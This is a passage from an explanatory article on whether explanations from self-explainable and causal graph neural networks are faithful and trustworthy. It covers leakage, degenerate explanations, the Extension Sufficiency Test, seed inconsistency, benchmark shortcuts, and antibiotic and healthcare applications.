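| Pooling only over the explanation | 58% | 58 |
| All three repairs | 75% | 61 |

The same repairs also lowered accuracy in some cases. Setting low scores to 0 reduced GSAT's accuracy on familiar motif graphs from 92% to 53%, probably because gradient-based training works poorly with exact zeros. On motif graphs with new bases, pooling only over the explanation raised GSAT's faithfulness from 58 to 60 but lowered its accuracy from 75% to 59%.

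The researchers expect accuracy to fall in such cases if the explanation is poor, because a model that has to rely on the wrong subgraph loses any useful information it was getting from the rest of the graph. GSAT's explanations overlapped with the true motifs by only about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Faithfulness improves predictions on shifted data only if the extractor also finds the causal subgraph C.

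Even if no information from outside the selected subgraph leaks into the classifier, the prediction can still depend on the rest of the graph, because the extractor processes the whole graph to select that subgraph. For example, replacing a tree with a wheel in the non-causal part may lead the extractor to select a different subgraph, which may change the prediction.

### One weighted graph or many sampled ones

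Soft scores cause a further problem, according to Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* If an edge's score is the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation, the scores define a probability for every possible subgraph. The model's prediction should then be the average of the classifier's outputs over all these subgraphs:

F(α; G) = Σ f(R) × Π αₑ × Π (1 − αₑ).

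The sum is over every subgraph R, where f(R) is the classifier's output for R and αₑ is the score of edge e. One product is over the edges in R and the other is over the edges outside it. This average is called the *subgraph multilinear extension*.

The sum usually has too many terms to compute, so GSAT and similar models run the classifier only once, on a graph that uses the scores as edge weights. This can give a very different result from the sum. Suppose each of a house's six edges has a score of 0.7, and the classifier answers "house" if the edge weights add up to more than four. They add up to 4.2, so it answers "house" with certainty. But if we sample each edge with probability 0.7, five or six edges are present only 42% of the time, so the correct average is 0.42.

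Chen and colleagues prove that a GNN with more than one round of weighted messages can't in general reproduce the average over sampled subgraphs, even if it uses only linear operations. This is because a message can cross an edge and come back. If the edge has a weight of 0.7, the round trip multiplies the message by 0.49. But if the edge is sampled with probability 0.7, it is either present for both crossings or absent for both, so the average factor is 0.7.

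This error gives the extractor misleading feedback about which edges improve the prediction. It also makes predictions less sensitive to the scores. When the researchers randomly changed the scores, GSAT's predictions changed only a third to a half as much as those of a model that averaged over sampled subgraphs.

They propose two remedies. GMT-sam samples several subgraphs, averages the predictions during training, and then trains a new classifier for the finished extractor. More samples bring it closer to the correct average. GMT-lin is cheaper and applies the scores in only one round of message passing. These are the results on Spurious-Motif with the 90% shortcut, where the middle column measures how well the scores rank motif edges above others (50 is chance):

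| Method | Ranking of motif edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 65.3 | 45.4% |
| GMT-lin | 80.6 | 46.2% |
| GMT-sam | 73.5 | 55.8% |

GMT-lin was the best at finding the motif, but its predictions were hardly better than GSAT's. One possible reason is leakage. GMT-lin applies the scores in only one round, so messages cross the base's edges at full strength in the others.

### The green node

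In all these leaks, information reaches the classifier without passing through the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) describe a different failure, in which the classifier uses only the explanation but the explanation is still useless.

Their example uses graphs of red and blue nodes, where the label is the more common color and ties count as red. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, neither of which has any edges. A model could work as follows:

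1. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes.
2. If there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, it selects the green node. Otherwise, it selects the violet node.
3. The classifier answers "red" if it receives the green node and "blue" if it receives the violet one.

For a graph with 30 red nodes and 20 blue ones, this model gives the right answer and highlights the green node. But every graph contains the green node, so it can't distinguish red graphs from blue ones. The extractor has solved the task and encoded the answer in its choice of node. A model with the opposite code would be just as accurate and would highlight the violet node instead.

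None of the four repairs prevents this. The scores can be exactly 0 or 1, the node can keep its original features, and the classifier can ignore everything else. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations *degenerate*.

The theorem applies to data in which each graph has one definite label and all graphs contain the same set of nodes, one for each label. The extractor must fully select or reject each node and must select at least one. Under these conditions, a model that uses the shared nodes as a code for the labels minimizes the training objective of each of five methods: GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN.

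SMGNN's objective penalizes the share of nodes in the explanation. The green node alone, one of 52 nodes, is as small as a non-empty explanation can be. An explanation that guarantees the answer "red" whichever other nodes are present would need 20 red nodes, so its size penalty would be 20 times as large. The penalty is meant to make explanations easy to read, but here it favors one that does not explain the answer.

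CAL, an explicitly causal method, combines the representation of an explanation with that of another graph's remainder and keeps the explanation's label, as GREA does. It also trains a separate classifier to give every label equal probability from the remainder alone. A model can meet both requirements by representing every remainder as a list of zeros. Swapping remainders then has no effect on its predictions, so the model passes this test of causality without finding C.

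An extended version of the theorem covers codes made of subgraphs that don't appear in every graph, as long as those subgraphs are no larger than the correct explanation. For example, most organic molecules contain both carbon and hydrogen, and in these a model could select one carbon atom to mean "mutagenic" and one hydrogen atom to mean "harmless". SMGNN's objective penalizes either choice less than selecting the three atoms of a nitro group.

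### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Some common tests of faithfulness fail to identify the green node as an unfaithful explanation. Deleting edges doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes. Deleting everything except the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, which counts as a tie, so the answer is still "red". Replacing the rest of the graph with the rest of another red graph doesn't change the answer either.

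Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose the *Extension Sufficiency Test* (EST), which allows any combination of deletions outside the explanation. For an explanation R of a graph G, it measures

EST(R, G) = the largest difference between f(G) and f(G′),

where G′ can be any graph that contains R and is part of G. There are usually too many such graphs to try them all, so the test samples them:

1. Keep the explanation, and keep each other node with a probability of 1/2.
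2. Among the edges that remain outside the explanation, keep each with a probability of 1/2.
3. Run the whole model on the result, including the extractor.
4. Repeat this 50 times, and reject the explanation if the predicted label changes even once.

With 30 red nodes and 20 blue ones, about 6% of random samples contain more blue nodes than red ones. The chance that at least one of 50 samples does is 95%, so the test will probably reject the green node. Averaging the 50 results would hide such a rare change. With 60 red nodes and 20 blue ones, however, the samples almost never have a blue majority, and the test accepts the same useless explanation.

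Researchers can also induce degenerate explanations deliberately, and doing so provided a set of models known to give unfaithful explanations. EST rejected 94–100% of these explanations for digits and molecules, but only 48–62% for red-and-blue graphs and sentences. In one of the red-and-blue cases, taking more samples raised the rejection rate to about 65%.

The test also gives false alarms, because a graph with half its nodes missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. The researchers accept this because they consider it worse to trust a misleading explanation than to reject a good one. In their experiments, EST rejected only 1–7% of explanations that contained all the relevant information.

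That check covered red-and-blue graphs and digits, but not molecules. Deleting random atoms from a molecule usually breaks the rules of bonding, so false alarms could be more common with molecules. A high rejection rate is therefore weaker evidence of a bad explanation for molecules.

An explanation can pass EST even if it includes irrelevant nodes along with the relevant ones, and an explanation that consists of the whole graph always passes. EST also only deletes parts of a graph and never adds any. It can't replace a tree with a ladder, for example, so it doesn't show whether the prediction would stay the same in an environment with different bases.

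### What ordinary training produced

The theorem shows that degenerate solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. Azzolin and colleagues therefore trained models with the models' usual objectives, choosing settings that favored small explanations. The table leaves out two cases in which DIR predicted too poorly to be worth testing.

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Explanations rejected by EST |
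|---|---|---|---|
| Red-and-blue graphs | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% |
| Red-and-blue graphs | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% |
| Red-and-blue graphs | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% |

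The two digit models gave very different explanations, although the theorem covers both. GSAT highlighted the digit and some of the background. In the examples shown, SMGNN highlighted background pixels, which alone can't account for its 86.8% accuracy. SMGNN's size penalty was 100 times as strong as in the group's standard setup, so this result was obtained under unusually strong pressure toward small explanations.

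The theorem doesn't cover DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the graph, but DIR can still fail in the same way. When it could keep only 1% of the nodes in red-and-blue graphs, one trained DIR model selected the violet node for one label and usually a blue node for the other. When limited to 10% of the words in a sentence, DIR often selected punctuation or words such as "the".

A rejected explanation can still be relevant. On the red-and-blue graphs, one GSAT model typically highlighted a single red node for "red" and a single blue node for "blue". The color is relevant, but EST rejects these minimal explanations as incomplete.

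Low rejection rates also need careful interpretation. GSAT's rate on sentences was zero because it highlighted every word. SMGNN's 4.3% is more encouraging because its explanations picked out emotional words that plausibly determine the sentiment.

### Can better design and training prevent this?

The table shows that GSAT on digits and SMGNN on sentences mostly avoided degenerate explanations, which defenders of self-explainable models can cite in their favor. Azzolin and colleagues agree that training can lead to informative explanations, but note that users can't control whether it does.

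Users can control the size penalty, and moderate values seem safer. Tai and colleagues varied SMGNN's penalty on graphs containing a house or cycle motif. Accuracy was about 95–97% with weaker penalties, 93% with a weight of 0.5 and 81% with a weight of 1. Under the strongest penalties, even the scores of motif edges depended on the scores of the edges around them. But too weak a penalty can produce explanations that include almost the whole graph.

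The same work explains why a model that receives its own explanation often selects something different. Weakening or removing edges changes the messages that reach the remaining nodes, and this changes the scores computed from those nodes. Tai and colleagues think that edges the model treats as important keep high scores anyway, while the scores of some others depend mostly on their surroundings. This suggests a simple correction called Self-Denoising, which runs the model a second time on its own explanation and lowers the scores that changed:

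new score = old score × (1 − η × change), with a minimum of 0.

Suppose a tree edge has a score of 0.9 in the first run and 0.4 in the second, while a house edge has 0.8 both times. With η = 1, the tree edge drops to 0.45 and the house edge stays at 0.8, so the house edge now correctly ranks higher. The correction needs no further training and adds about 4–6% to the computing time.

It cleans up noisy explanations but wouldn't expose the green node. If the extractor receives only the green node, it finds no red or blue nodes, treats this as a tie and selects the green node again. The explanation stays the same because the score doesn't change.

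Another remedy, developed for models that classify text, adds a network that predicts the label from the remainder. Training rewards the extractor when this network predicts wrongly. The green node would then be a bad choice, because the added network could predict the label by counting the red and blue nodes left in the remainder.

In Spurious-Motif, this remedy would require the extractor to include the tree along with the house, because the tree also helps to predict the label. CIGA instead rewards its extractor for leaving the base (here, the tree) in the remainder. A causal explanation requires the base to stay outside the subgraph and to have no effect on the output, and neither kind of training guarantees both.

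## When does a causal explanation deserve trust?

A causal explanation deserves trust when evidence supports the claim its user needs. For example, an auditor looking for shortcuts needs evidence of what the model relies on, while a chemist looking for a mechanism needs evidence of what causes the property.

Suppose a model predicts mutagenicity from a carbon scaffold that was common among the mutagenic compounds in its training data. If an explainer highlights the nitro group in each molecule, an auditor will probably approve the model, because nitro groups are a known cause of mutations. The model will then flag harmless compounds that have the same scaffold. If the explainer highlights the scaffold instead, the auditor can catch the problem, but a chemist who mistakes the scaffold for the cause of mutations may spend months modifying the wrong part of the molecule.

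### Loan applicants and cancer genes

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* studies this conflict using Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. A feature's share is the average change in expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features. The interventional version sets the revealed features from outside. The observational version conditions on them, so a feature can get credit for what it indicates about the others, as in the example from Janzing and colleagues.

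The first application is a model that predicts loan defaults. Hypothetical applicants changed up to ten features to the average value, starting with those with the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster when applicants followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the observational one.

This result follows from the definitions. In a linear model, the interventional value of feature i is

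φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where βᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ is the applicant's value and μᵢ is the average. That is exactly how much the model's score changes when the applicant moves to the average. The experiment also measured success by the model's prediction, not by repayment. An applicant could follow the advice, get the loan and be no more able to repay it.

The second application uses real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and a simulated drug response, computed as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking because it also assigned importance to genes the model had dropped. Another solution was to train a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes and then rank the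 genes by interventional values. That took seconds, compared with six hours for the observational calculation.

An explanation can be "true to the data" without identifying causes. The observational version also credits a gene that merely correlates with a causal one. In another test, it credited body mass index for a mortality model's predictions, even though the model didn't use body mass index. A biologist can use such a ranking to decide which genes to test, but still needs the tests to show which ones matter. The ranking may also help an auditor, because it can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its designers left out.

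### When the planted answer is wrong

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, also object to scoring explainers against a planted motif that the GNN may not use. For example, a model trained to tell houses from cycles could learn to detect only cycles and predict "house" whenever it finds none, in which case the house would play no special part in the prediction.

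*XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024) identifies a shortcut in three synthetic benchmarks. In one of them, each graph joins a random base to either a house or a five-node cycle. The house has six edges and the cycle has five, so in a graph of 25 nodes, nodes average 2.08 neighbors with a house and exactly 2 with a cycle. A model can get every label right from this average without recognizing either shape.

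Fontanesi and colleagues trained three kinds of GNN (GESN, GIN and GC), and all reached 100% accuracy on the test graphs. Unlike the other two, GESN uses random message-passing weights that are never trained. The researchers then compared explanations with two possible answers: the planted motif, and the nodes with more than three neighbors, which raise the average. The table gives the results for CAM, an explainer that computes each node's contribution to the final output. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

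| Task | Answer | GESN | GIN | GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House or cycle | Planted motif | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| House or cycle | Nodes with many neighbors | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Grid or no grid | Planted motif | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Grid or no grid | Nodes with many neighbors | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Grid and house, or only one | Planted motif | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Grid and house, or only one | Nodes with many neighbors | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

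On all three tasks, GESN's explanations perfectly match the nodes with many neighbors. A benchmark that compared them only with the planted motif would give them mediocre scores, even though they probably describe GESN correctly.

It is less clear what GIN and GC use. On the last task, CAM's explanations of both models match the planted motif better, but those from another explainer, Integrated Gradients, match the nodes with many neighbors perfectly. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this perfect match to how gradients work when node features carry no information.

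Editing the graphs would be a more direct test. Adding one edge to the base of a cycle graph gives it the same average number of neighbors as a house graph. A model that relies on the average should then switch its answer to "house", while a model that recognizes the cycle should not.

Benchmark designers can avoid this shortcut. In a fourth dataset, the label depends on the color of the houses, and the average number of neighbors has the same range for both labels. On this dataset, CAM and Integrated Gradients scored at least 0.94 against the planted houses for all three models.

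Even a model that uses the motif may need only part of it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle inside a house can produce the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house. The paper proposes searching for the most compact motif that predicts a given GNN's output and using that motif as the correct answer. This would help an auditor, but a chemist learns little about a molecule from knowing that one network needs only a fragment of the relevant group.

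*Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that different subgraphs can produce the same output as the full graph, so a search for the smallest such subgraph can return a spurious explanation. It warns that the problem is worse for GNNs that predict poorly, which are the models an auditor most needs to understand.

Some tests need no planted answer. *Zorro* (2021) and *BAGEL* (2022) measure a form of sufficiency by replacing the features outside an explanation with other values. *BAGEL* also treats an explanation's size as an important criterion, because the full input is faithful too. *Zorro* notes that an explanation can do well on one such criterion and badly on another.

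Scoring explanations by out-of-distribution accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues propose, doesn't help the auditor. Their score comes from a new model trained to concentrate on the highlighted nodes, not from the model under audit. An explainer that didn't use the audited model and always highlighted nitro groups could get an excellent score.

The score is more useful to the chemist, because a cause should keep predicting the label when the data change. But a non-causal scaffold would also score well if its relation to the label happened to be the same in every test set.

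### Different seeds, different explanations

A GNN starts training from random weights determined by a number called the seed. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that self-explainable models trained with different seeds give inconsistent explanations. The paper attributes this to redundancy. If the penalty on the size of an explanation is weak, the explanation can include edges that the prediction doesn't need.

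Suppose ten models each highlight ten edges in a graph made of a house motif attached to a tree. Each model highlights all six edges of the house and four random edges from the tree's 20. Any two models then agree on only 6.8 of their ten edges on average, although all ten highlight the whole house.

Tai and colleagues conclude that redundancy is hard to eliminate but combining the explanations of several models in an ensemble reduces the harm. In the example, we could keep only the edges that at least six of the ten models select. All six house edges would remain, and a tree edge would remain in only about one ensemble in eight.

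Ensembles suit the chemist better than the auditor. If a company uses only one of the ten models, the combined explanation may leave out edges that model relies on. Even for the chemist, agreement among the models doesn't prove a cause. If the base is the easier pattern to learn, all ten models may rely on it, and every explanation may highlight it. Disagreement doesn't prove error either, because some labels, such as the majority color in the red-and-blue graphs, allow many equally good explanations.

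A self-consistency check tests whether a single model selects the same edges again when given its own explanation as input. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that self-consistency is closely tied to faithfulness. They found that fine-tuning a model to be more self-consistent improved its explanations on several measures.

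The same group's Self-Denoising method, described earlier, lowers the scores of edges that change between the two runs, by an amount that depends on a setting η. Tai and colleagues derive how large η must be to correct a wrong ranking:

η > (m⁻ − m⁺) / (m⁻Δ⁻ − m⁺Δ⁺).

Here m⁻ and m⁺ are the scores of an unimportant edge and an important one, and Δ⁻ and Δ⁺ are how much each score changes. In the earlier example, where a tree edge's score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and a house edge's score stays at 0.8, any η above 0.22 ranks the house edge first. If the tree edge's score falls only to 0.8, η has to exceed 1.11. If neither score changes, no value of η corrects the ranking.

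Self-Denoising can therefore remove accidental edges but not a shortcut the model selects consistently. Tai and colleagues found that Self-Denoising and ensembles complement each other, which suggests they remove different kinds of noise.

### Antibiotics tested in the laboratory

Laboratory tests can provide evidence that no computation on a model's inputs can. Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, used a GNN's explanations to choose which compounds to test:

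1. They measured how well 39,312 compounds inhibited the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and how toxic the compounds were to human cells.
2. They trained ensembles of GNNs on the results and predicted the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 other compounds.
3. For compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, they looked for substructures that accounted for the predicted activity.
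4. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory.

Active compounds were more common in structural classes based on these substructures. One class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and reduced MRSA infections in mice.

Adding a compound to bacteria is a real intervention, so these tests are strong evidence that the compounds work. The enrichment also suggests that the substructures help predict activity in new compounds. But compounds that share a substructure often resemble each other in other ways, so the enrichment alone doesn't show that the substructure causes the activity. Comparing pairs of compounds that differ only in that substructure would provide stronger evidence.

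The tests provide little evidence about whether the explanations were faithful to the GNN. Finding a good antibiotic didn't require that evidence, because an explanation that misdescribed the GNN could still have led to one.

Identifying a substructure alone also does not explain how the compounds act. Further experiments suggested that they disrupt the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane. Highlighting atoms could not have shown this, because the molecular graph does not include the membrane.

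### Hospitals and causal claims

The case for causal GNNs in healthcare still rests mostly on hoped-for benefits. Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025) review uses such as psychiatric diagnosis, cancer subtyping and drug recommendation in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*. They envision "causal digital twins", models of individual patients on which doctors could try out treatments, but say these have yet to be fully realized.

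Their argument begins with documented failures of ordinary models, but finding the causes of the label would not always have prevented these failures. One risk algorithm underestimated the health needs of Black patients because it used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. A model that identified exactly what causes high costs would have had the same fault, because it would still have been predicting costs instead of need.

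In another case, models rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A faithful explanation would have shown an auditor that asthma lowered the models' risk predictions. A causal explanation of the outcome is harder to specify. Asthma may really have lowered the overall risk in those hospitals by leading to more treatment, but a doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know the risk without that extra treatment. An explanation of "the cause of the outcome" is therefore too vague unless it specifies which intervention it is about.

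The edges in biological networks look like causal links but may not be. The expression of two genes can rise and fall together because a third gene regulates both, and a network inferred from such data may still connect them. Physical contact between two proteins doesn't establish a causal relation either. Mesinovic and colleagues recommend treating these networks as candidate causal structures until experiments confirm them.

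Experimental data don't automatically solve this. Mesinovic and colleagues describe a benchmark for inferring gene networks in which established methods that used experimental data initially did no better than methods that used only observational data. Newer methods used the experimental data more effectively and performed substantially better.

The review also warns of "causal-washing", the use of causal language without rigorous evidence, and proposes separating causally inspired models from causally validated discoveries. By this standard, DIR and CIGA are causally inspired, because causal diagrams guided their design. A subgraph they select in a molecule would need experimental support to count as a validated cause.

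### What to ask for

Users should first ask whether "causal" refers to the label or to the model's output, because the evidence they need depends on the answer.

An auditor should ask for tests on the exact model in use, including its extractor. The tests should change the graph outside the highlighted subgraph in ways that new data might, for instance by exchanging the scaffold as well as deleting bonds. The report should state which changes the testers allowed and how many they tried. If none of 50 randomly chosen changes alters a prediction, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such changes would. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 changes, again with none altering the prediction. The auditor should also ask whether the explanation does better than random subgraphs of the same size, and whether changing the highlighted subgraph alters the prediction.

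A chemist should ask why the method chose this subgraph over others that predict the label equally well. The choice could rest on labeled environments, an assumption about which pattern is stronger, or an expert's prior knowledge. Checking which edges recur across random seeds is a cheap way to discard accidental ones before paying for experiments. The experiments should compare many pairs of molecules that differ only in the highlighted group, and try more than one replacement for it.

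Someone who only wants reliable predictions can just compare the model's accuracy with that of ERM on newly labeled examples, if there are enough of them. With 100 molecules and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is four percentage points, so a lead of one or two points could easily be due to chance. A clear lead would be a good reason to use the model in the environment the examples came from, even if nobody knows whether its subgraphs are causal.
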